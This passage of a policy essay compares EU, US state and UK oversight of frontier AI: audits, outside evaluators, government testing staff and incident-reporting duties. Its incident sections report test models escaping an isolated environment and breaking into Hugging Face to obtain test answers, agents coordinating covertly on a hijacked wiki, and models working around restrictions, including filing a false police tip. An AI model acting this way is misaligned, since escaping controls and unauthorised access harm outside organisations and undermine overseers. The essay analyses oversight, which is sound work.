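If fines were the only consequence, Halden would release early under the Joint Commitment every time. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that companies also weigh other consequences, such as losing researchers, customers or lawsuits. If the European Commission ordered Halden to withdraw the model for six months, Halden would lose $1 billion in sales.

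The same incentive may explain why OpenAI changed its position on SB 53. It lobbied against the bill in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and improve their security, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI had just begun paying for both. A legal duty would make its competitors pay too, which could entrench OpenAI's lead but would also make it easier for OpenAI to keep its own promises.

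### What would settle the question

The critics are more convincing on promises to pause, since Anthropic cited its competitors as a reason for dropping one. The record on other costly safeguards is more mixed, and much of it is not public. The public hears when a company shelves a model, but rarely when managers release one over their staff's objections. A fair test would need a record of every release decision near a threshold, including what the safety staff recommended and what the company did. Anthropic's risk reports and the Illinois audits due from 2028 could supply part of that record.

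Researchers could also compare how a company changes its legal framework and its voluntary one over the same few years. If OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly loosen their voluntary promises but not the enforceable ones, the law is probably the reason. If they loosen both equally, California's approach of letting companies write their own rules would look much weaker.

New pledges would be easier to judge if, as Wang and colleagues recommend, each company made precise commitments suited to its business and reported publicly on what it did, perhaps after six months. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security follows this advice only in part. Ten companies signed it in November 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral but not Google or Meta. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms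 sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

A better test of voluntary promises will come under the Joint Commitment, when an auditor reports that a company's safeguards don't work and the company has to decide whether to postpone releasing its model, even though a rival has just released a stronger one.

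## Who checks the developer: auditors, outside evaluators and government testers

Each company in the Joint Commitment is due to hire an "independent external auditor or evaluator" by 31 December 2026. Auditors and evaluators do different jobs, and the accord lets the company choose between them.

An *audit* examines whether a company follows its own procedures. An auditor would confirm that Halden, the invented developer, ran the tests it promised and applied its 98% limit. The auditor would read Halden's safety framework, interview staff and check the records, but might never use the model.

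An *evaluation* tests the model itself. An evaluator would attack Halden-4's safeguards and count how often the attacks worked.

An *inspection* can include both kinds of work, but the inspectors act for an authority that can demand documents and access. Halden therefore can't turn away the European Commission's AI Office as it could an outside evaluator.

Suppose Halden gave its testers two days to get past the safeguards, they succeeded in 1% of attempts, and Halden released the model. With two months, they would have succeeded in 12%. If Halden's framework doesn't specify how long testing lasts, an auditor would find that the company had followed it. An evaluator with a month and good tools would probably get much closer to 12%. An inspector could demand the testing records, see that testing lasted only two days, and repeat the test.

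Audits also find problems that evaluations miss. Testing would not reveal that Halden's managers had overruled the safety team or that its board never saw the results.

### Outside evaluators under the European Code

The EU's Code of Practice is the only arrangement already operating that commits developers to have outsiders test a model before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the terms. For each systemic risk, the developer must find independent evaluators who know the subject and have experience testing models. It must give them adequate time, computing power and access, which can include access to the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.

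The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts without their permission. A developer that could read the prompts could train its next model to pass the tests.

Industry representatives objected during the drafting that such access went far beyond normal practice, in which companies admitted a few chosen assessors under strict conditions. Their security concern was reasonable, because criminals would want to steal a version of the model without safeguards. But an evaluator who can only use the public product will mostly learn how well the safeguards work, and very little about what the model could do without them.

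A signatory does not need outside evaluators in two cases. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that the developer knows well. The reference model must either have been on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on quick tests, apart from trivial differences, and the developer must know of no reason to expect more risk. Halden could use this exception for a smaller, cheaper version of Halden-4. It could hardly use it for Halden-5, since companies release new flagship models because they are more capable.

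The other exception applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, because Halden could offer a low fee or insist on confidentiality terms that no serious evaluator would accept. But it would have to justify the failed search in its report to the AI Office, which could ask to see the public call.

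Some developers will search in good faith and still not find a qualified evaluator. Christoph describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The think tank interface recommended a similar exception, with a four-week search, partly because a firm requirement would encourage new evaluators to enter the market.

The Code's test of independence also needs more detail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. It's unclear whether a firm that earns a third of its income from Halden would pass. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has been consulting experts on requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications.

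Halden must send the AI Office any available reports from its evaluators, explain why it chose those evaluators and describe how their findings influenced its decision. The evaluators keep control over publication. Halden doesn't have to follow their advice, but releasing a model they considered dangerous would be hard to explain to a regulator.

The Code also protects researchers who test the model after release. Halden must publish criteria for choosing them and may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules on safety and user data. It generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

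### Experts the Commission chooses

The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, according to its *Article 92* page, so the AI Office doesn't have to rely on evaluators the developer picked. These experts can come from the Scientific Panel, whose members will also advise on how to test models, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

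Under the European Commission's (2025) rules, panel members must be independent of every AI provider, and the Commission pays them for work the AI Office requests. An expert who reports that Halden-4 is dangerous therefore does not lose a client. But many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them, or did until recently, so a strict independence rule shrinks an already small pool of experts.

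### Auditors in Illinois and Washington

The American proposals rely more on audits. The Joint Commitment's auditor reports to the company's board on whether its controls work, and from 2028 the Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has followed its own framework.

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from June 2026, would create a stronger kind of auditor, an *independent verification organisation*. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the federal government would license these organisations, whereas Illinois has no licensing system. They would see unredacted material and would have to report what they examined, how they examined it, what limits the developer placed on them and any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness".

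The requirement to state limits is useful because readers of the report would at least learn if Halden refused to show the auditor the testing records. These auditors would also judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, so they could criticise Halden for giving its testers only two days, even if its framework allowed that.

An auditor would also have to file a supplementary report if new evidence undermined an earlier favourable finding. CAISI's director could order extra audits after a serious incident or a major change to a model, or to verify an earlier audit.

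### Testing by government institutes

AISI and CAISI mostly evaluate models. They don't charge developers for testing, so they have no paying client to please. But they need developers' agreement to test unreleased models, and they can't make developers act on the results.

Goryachev (2026) reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that the White House reviewed a voluntary testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August 2026. The threshold for submitting a model is classified. There are decent security reasons for that, but it means the public can't tell whether a company withheld a model it should have submitted.

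| Check | Who chooses and pays | Access | Standard | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators under the EU Code | Developer chooses; the Code doesn't specify who pays | Adequate access, including a version with few safeguards | Developer's own risk limits | AI Office; the public if the evaluator publishes | Developer explains its decision to the AI Office |
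| AI Office inspection | Commission | Whatever the Commission demands, including weights | The AI Act | Commission and developer | Orders, withdrawal or fines |
| Joint Commitment auditor | Developer | Unspecified | Whether controls work as intended | Board committee | Board must ensure repairs |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Developer; the fee can't depend on the result | Unredacted documents | Developer's framework and transparency duties | Developer; the public gets a redacted copy | State can seek penalties for violations |
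| Great American AI Act draft | Developer, from licensed organisations | Unredacted material | Federal duties, and whether precautions are adequate | Developer; enforcement authorities may get findings | Possible extra audits, and fines for violations |
| AISI and CAISI | Government | Whatever the developer agrees to | The institute's own tests | Developer and government; some findings are public | Developer decides |

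The developer chooses the checker in four of the six rows. In three of those four, it also pays.

### The trouble with choosing your own auditor

Desai, who heads the assurance firm Schellman, argues that the Joint Commitment leaves out the rules that make an audit worthwhile, because it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then assesses them. An auditor could also agree to a narrow scope, find nothing wrong within it and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement.

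Desai's commercial interest, which she discloses, is a good reason to be careful about her remedies, but evidence from other industries supports her diagnosis.

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment there with 473 plants. Under the ordinary system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did, so the auditors were missing or hiding nearly nine in ten violations.

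The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and later paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants in that group cut their pollution.

A Gujarati textile mill is very different from an AI company, and a large audit firm has more reputation to lose than a small local one. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. But smoke is much easier to measure than whether an AI model is dangerous. If auditors misreported a simple reading to please a client, they could more easily do the same with a judgement that nobody can check.

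Large audit firms can also give in to pressure from clients. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen would have risked losing both payments if it had upset Enron's managers. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts in accounts that Andersen had approved.

### Four remedies and a better one

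One of Desai's main remedies is accreditation, in which an outside body certifies that auditors are competent and impartial. It would keep out firms that know nothing about AI, but accredited auditors would still want their clients to hire them again. American financial auditors must register with a public board that inspects their work. In its 2024 inspections, the board found that in 39% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% the year before. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, and a weak audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, but these are poor results for a profession with detailed rules and decades of practice. Still, the public knows about the problem only because the board inspects the auditors.

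Public standards would give an AI auditor a firmer basis than the client's own framework. Desai welcomes a new product that combines an established security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents, offered by a professional body for accountants and the AI certification company AIUC. This is useful for a business buying an AI agent, but an auditor couldn't use it to judge whether Halden's 98% limit is strict enough to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody has yet agreed how to measure that.

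Rotation stops an auditor from becoming too comfortable with a client. In the US, the partner who leads a public company's audit must change after five years, and EU law generally requires such companies to change their audit firm after ten. AI changes a great deal in five years, so a rotation rule for frontier developers would need much shorter intervals. Such a rule would be difficult to follow if only a few firms could do the work.

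Liability would make auditors pay for careless work. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone after the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. TÜV visited the factory eight times over about a decade and announced every visit in advance. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent. The risk of such a judgment should make AI auditors more careful, but it could also lead them to narrow the scope of their audits and add pages of disclaimers. Nonprofit evaluators might stop working altogether, because they couldn't afford to lose a single case.

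The Gujarat experiment suggests that a more direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their auditors. A regulator could charge each large developer a fee, pay auditors from the common fund and assign them. There is a precedent for such a levy in New York, which will make large developers contribute to the cost of supervision. The regulator would also need to repeat a sample of the auditors' work. The Great American AI Act draft includes a similar power, to order an audit that verifies an earlier one, and Congress could adopt it without the rest of the draft. Even if developers still chose their auditors, an auditor who expected someone to repeat one test in ten would have a good reason to report honestly.

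Repeat tests need people who can do them, and there aren't many.

### How many experts each government has

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office unit responsible for the safety of general-purpose models had 36 staff shortly before its powers began. Another report put the number at about 40, out of 140 people in the AI Office.

| | AI Office safety unit | AISI | CAISI |
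|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 36 to about 40 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | A small team within the federal measurement agency |
| Money | A tender of about €9 million in 2025 for outside technical help over several years | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Up to $10 million in 2024 to set up its predecessor |
| Access to closed models | Can compel it | By agreement | By agreement |

The budget figures cover different things and are only a rough guide, but AISI clearly has far more money for testing than the other two. The draft federal act would give CAISI $300 million over three years, which would make its funding comparable to AISI's.

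A rough calculation shows how far 36 people would go. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have the systemic-risk duties. Suppose there are 15, each releasing two important models a year, and that the AI Office wanted to test every model itself for the four dangers the Code names. Using the Code's 20 working days per test, and assuming three testers each time:

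15 × 2 × 4 × 20 × 3 = 7,200 working days a year

At 220 working days per person, that is 33 full-time testers, or nearly the whole unit. Almost nobody would be left to read companies' reports, answer whistleblowers or investigate incidents. With only five companies, the AI Office would still need 11 testers, almost a third of the unit. In practice, it will have to test a few models and rely on developers' own claims about the rest.

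In July 2025, the same drafters called for 100 people in the safety unit. Christoph reports that the policy organisation Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that criticism of the Commission's resources continued in October 2026.

Recruitment is an obstacle as well as money. The drafters urged the Commission to copy AISI's approach to hiring, fearing that much of the world's best talent would otherwise join institutes like AISI instead of the AI Office. AISI approached leading researchers directly, travelled to California to meet them, paid far more than usual government salaries and hired quickly. As a result, it recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI has the stronger team despite its weaker legal position because Britain made hiring easy before it made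 any rules, whereas the EU made rules first.

### Power without experts, or experts without power

Suppose ten developers each release a model with one serious hidden flaw, and a good team finds such a flaw three times in four. If AISI has enough staff to test all ten models but two developers refuse access, it finds about six flaws. If the AI Office can get access to all ten but has enough staff to test only four, it finds about three.

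On those invented numbers, AISI finds twice as much as the AI Office, because it has more expertise, even though it lacks legal power. But the two developers that refused may well have had the most to hide, and the AI Office could test their models first. It could also order them to fix what it found, while AISI would have to persuade them. For now, AISI probably finds more flaws in the models of companies that want to know about them, but legal power is most useful against companies that don't want to know.

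Governments can have both skilled testers and a legal right of access. Hiring 60 more testers would cost the EU a few million euros a year, and the UK Parliament could give AISI a right of access in a short bill. The EU's shortage of testers may take longer to fix than the UK's lack of access, because people with these skills are scarce.

A direct comparison would help to settle which arrangement finds more. The AI Office and AISI could test the same model without sharing results until both had finished. Suppose AISI found 12 serious flaws and the AI Office found eight, of which six were the same. Statisticians who count wild animals use such overlaps to estimate how many they have missed:

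12 × 8 ÷ 6 = 16 flaws in total

AISI would have found about three-quarters of the flaws and the AI Office half. Two flaws would have escaped both teams, though that estimate is probably too low because the teams would tend to miss the same hard-to-find flaws.

A count of flaws would not show whether developers fixed them. To show that, all three government bodies would need to publish how often they asked for access, how often a developer refused or delayed, and how many serious findings the developer fixed before release. They could do this without naming companies or describing any flaw. The case for compulsory testing is weaker than it looks if developers nearly always grant AISI access and fix what it finds. But if they fix the easy problems and release models with the hard ones, Britain needs a law more than it needs more testers.

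## What regulators learn when something goes wrong: the Hugging Face incident

Government testers see only some of a company's models, so regulators also depend on developers to tell them when something goes wrong. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. The incident is a good test of the three regimes because the main facts are public and lawyers have had months to debate them.

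### What happened and who told whom

OpenAI (2026) reports that it was measuring how well its models could hack, in an environment it had isolated from the internet. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that it could see what the models could do. The models found a way onto the internet and, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, broke into the company's database and obtained answers to the test.

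The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident under European law may depend on this difference.

The models spent roughly four days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped them without knowing whose they were. According to IAPP, the company alerted the authorities and reported that an AI agent had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the models as its own on 21 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

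A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services. It was working with the security company CrowdStrike to check what had happened, and with the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved.

The public therefore had a fairly full account within two weeks. But the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, points out that almost all of it came from the company responsible. OpenAI probably also had little choice about going public, since Hugging Face had already detected and announced the intrusion.

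### What each law counts as an incident

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September. Companies and officials have had little practice with any of these rules.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes:

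- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Commission issued draft guidance in September 2025, but wrote it for providers of high-risk systems, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

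Those providers report under Article 73. The vendor of the hiring tool that wrongly rejected older applicants would have to report as soon as it established that the tool had probably caused unlawful discrimination, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. It could send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Like the monitoring duty in Article 72, Article 73 will not cover any systems until December 2027.

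Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents but sets no deadline in days. The Code of Practice sets deadlines and, unlike the Act's definition of a serious incident, covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. Signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

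California's SB 53 lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

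The New York and Illinois laws share California's main definitions but give companies less time.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73: high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
| EU Article 55: models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
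| EU Code of Practice: signatories | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if the danger is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
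| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State officials |
| US federal law | None for AI models | Nobody |
| UK law | None for AI models | Nobody |

Suppose Halden-4, the invented model from earlier sections, escaped a test after its release and disrupted a hospital's computers, and a patient died. Under the Code, Halden would have ten days to report the death, or two if the disruption was serious and irreversible. In California it would have 15 days, and in Britain it would not have to report at all.

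If the hospital's staff had noticed in time and treated the patient safely, Halden would probably not have had to report anything in California, even though its model had done the same thing. Officials would then have missed a warning that could have helped them prevent a later death.

### Did OpenAI have to tell the European Commission?

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act's exemption for testing before release probably puts the hack outside the Act's reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

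The simplest reason to think they are right is that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe, as the Digital SME Alliance notes. Its provider therefore had duties under Article 55, which does not limit reporting to incidents that involve customers. This holds even if OpenAI replies that it was testing a version with reduced safeguards rather than the product on sale, because switching off the filters around a model does not make it a different model.

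The prototype is a much harder case. OpenAI said this unreleased model was mainly responsible for the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the prototype had been the only model involved, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report because the model was not on the market.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that a provider's duty to manage a model's systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." It also told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing the model on the market, and that the Commission would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty."

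One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, gives the Commission some guidance. It excludes a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if the use does not affect people's rights. A break-in that exposed personal data could affect those rights. But it would be odd if a prototype counted as released just because it had escaped.

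The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. That is a sensible aim, but the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does deliberately to gather data, and OpenAI was trying to keep its models contained. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, so applying it to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". The Commission would have a much stronger legal basis if legislators amended the exemption.

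It is also unclear whether the Act covers this type of harm. Hugging Face lost control of some datasets and credentials, which a court might not consider "serious harm to property". The Code settles this point for OpenAI, which signed it, because the hack was plainly a serious cybersecurity breach. Meta did not sign, so if one of its models did the same thing, Meta could argue that only the Act's four harms count.

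The Code gives a company five days to report, starting when it learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI had recognised its models on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it would have had to report by 21 July, the day it disclosed its involvement publicly. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for reporting late.

### What Brussels heard and when

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

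Both accounts can be true. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that the two companies had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". The AI Office doesn't publish such reports as they arrive, so members of parliament could easily have read about the hack on OpenAI's website first. The companies could also have informed the Commission only a few hours before the incidents became public. Benifei's complaint is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI broke the rules, but he has a point that elected politicians learn little from confidential reports.

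OpenAI was less forthcoming about two earlier incidents. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although Reuters had established that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web.

A Commission spokesman said on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Euractiv wrote on 18 September that the company had not reported this incident. The spokesman's statement is better evidence than Euractiv's article on whether a report eventually arrived. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI did not send one before the researchers went public.

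The second incident involved RubyGems, an online library of software. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had performed harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report.

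It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report either case. Nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki stole anything or caused measurable harm, and The Next Web points out that the Code sets no obvious deadline for an incident of that kind. But a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know that agents had coordinated on somebody else's website for two months without their developer stopping them.

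### Why SB 53 did not apply

California's SB 53 covers unreleased models as well as released ones, so it does not have the European problem. But the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

On the published facts, the state's reading is convincing. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out a reportable loss of control. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight can count as a catastrophic risk under the law only if it threatens mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, and it is reportable only if that risk materialises and causes harm.

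Deception is the closest fit. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not to elicit an escape. But getting around controls doesn't necessarily involve deceiving the developer. The state would also have had to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is hard to judge within 15 days.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model "autonomously" did something no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified, given that OpenAI called it unprecedented. New York's original RAISE Act had similar wording before the March amendments. Both states had narrowed their definitions before the hack,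 the first major case that would have tested the original wording.

### Lawsuits and proposals in the United States

California acted against OpenAI without needing an incident report. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Rob Bonta, the state's Attorney General, subpoenaed the company and then sued it in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards led to the hack.

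A large developer can violate SB 53 by ignoring its own framework, so a claim about safeguards doesn't depend on the law's reporting threshold. California's broader Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General sue over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court would still have to decide how much care a developer owes to strangers on the internet when testing a model that can hack.

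OpenAI also faces private claims. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lawsuit whose plaintiffs argue that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. Gori raised the same question about European product liability law, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether officials should examine what it did to prevent it. The second approach is much better, because almost any developer could truthfully say that it didn't want its models to hack anyone.

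The Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry. It would have an easier case if OpenAI had misled customers about its precautions than if the company had only been careless.

In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the hack as an example of the problem. Their bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. It would also require them to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out. OpenAI would therefore probably not have had to report the incident that the sponsors cited. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies knew of the hack, but the sponsors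 could still have changed it before introducing the bill.

OpenAI responded partly by asking for more law. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, and by 11 September it was calling for binding national rules. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) describes the call for national rules as a reversal. The extra monitoring and security OpenAI wanted in California could make an escape less likely, but wouldn't by themselves create a duty to report one. According to Euractiv, OpenAI also announced an internal framework in mid-September to speed up its own reporting, and disclosed more cases of models acting unexpectedly.

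### Further questions from Brussels, and none from London

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen announced the Commission's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic at a summit in Dublin in October and said the Commission stood "ready to take all necessary steps". The Commission later sent both companies further questions. It is also working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to MLex.

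This follow-up is the strongest argument for the European approach. Whether or not the companies had to report the incidents, the Commission could demand more information once it knew about them, and the companies would risk a fine for misleading replies.

British officials have no comparable power over developers. OpenAI's account of the hack cites tests by the AI Security Institute that showed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol carrying out long, complex cyber operations. British officials therefore understood the capability well, but OpenAI had no legal duty to tell them about the accident.

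Older British laws help only a little. An organisation must normally report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours, but here that duty would have fallen on Hugging Face, if the breach affected people in Britain. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime, but prosecutors have to prove that a person knew the access was unauthorised, so the offence does not fit an accident.

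The government's main response was Burnham's November call for the G20 to adopt rapid incident reporting. Until Parliament acts, a British minister who wants to know what happened in an OpenAI test must rely on the company to disclose it voluntarily.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's first incidents came to light days after OpenAI's. One of its recent models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed until that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" that led Irregular, a company hired to help with testing, to give the models internet access. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account by the end of that week.

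On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

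In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The police were right to be annoyed, since a false tip could send detectives after an innocent person. But it's hard to find a law that required Anthropic to tell them. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 did not apply. The tip caused none of the Act's four harms and was not a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. It also went to an American police force, so European officials would have had little reason to act. The White House task force warned about late notification but set no deadline.

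Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing cases that it could probably have kept quiet. Its disclosures also suggest that OpenAI's accident was not isolated. Soares reports that on 18 September, Google said a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. Within a few months, three leading developers had failed to keep models inside their tests.

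### Closing the gap over internal testing

The laws miss these incidents for different reasons. European law may exclude a model because it isn't on the market. Californian law includes that model but normally waits until somebody is hurt. Applied to four cases, the rules produce the following results:

| Case | EU | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model hacks a company during a test | Report within 5 days under the Code | No report, on the state's reading | No duty |
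| Unreleased model does the same | Disputed | No report, on the state's reading | No duty |
| Model sends police a false tip, which they ignore | Probably no report | No report | No duty |
| Released model escapes and causes a death | Report within 10 days under the Code | Report within 15 days | No duty |

The EU could close its gap by stating that the reporting duty covers any model that affects systems outside the company, whether or not the company has released it. Lagodinsky wants the Commission to clarify the exemption as soon as possible, and says the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models. Guidance would be quicker than an amendment, but a company facing a large fine would challenge it in court, whereas an amendment would settle the question.

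California, New York and Illinois need a different change, such as requiring a report whenever a model enters a system without the owner's permission or escapes its developer's control, even if it does no damage. Similarly, European airlines must report events that could have endangered an aircraft, normally within 72 hours, because investigators learn as much from a near miss as from a crash.

The obvious objection is that regulators would drown in trivial reports. A rough calculation suggests they wouldn't. Suppose 15 developers each had one reportable event a week:

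15 × 52 = 780 reports a year

If each report took an official a full day, the work would occupy three or four people, or about a tenth of the AI Office's safety unit. Companies could report minor events in a monthly summary, leaving officials more time for a case like the Hugging Face incident.

A stronger objection is that companies may disclose less if their reports help people sue them. OpenAI published a fairly detailed account of the hack and was then sued over it, and other developers will have noticed. European aviation law deals with this by restricting how authorities and employers can use a report against the person who made it, except in cases such as gross negligence. Legislators could protect prompt, honest reports from AI companies in a similar way, while still letting victims sue over the harm.

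Reporting also won't stop a model from escaping. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators' powers to prevent such incidents matter more. He suggested that they could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem. Anthropic voluntarily restricted internet access for its evaluations in October, so this is workable, though some tests become less realistic without the internet.

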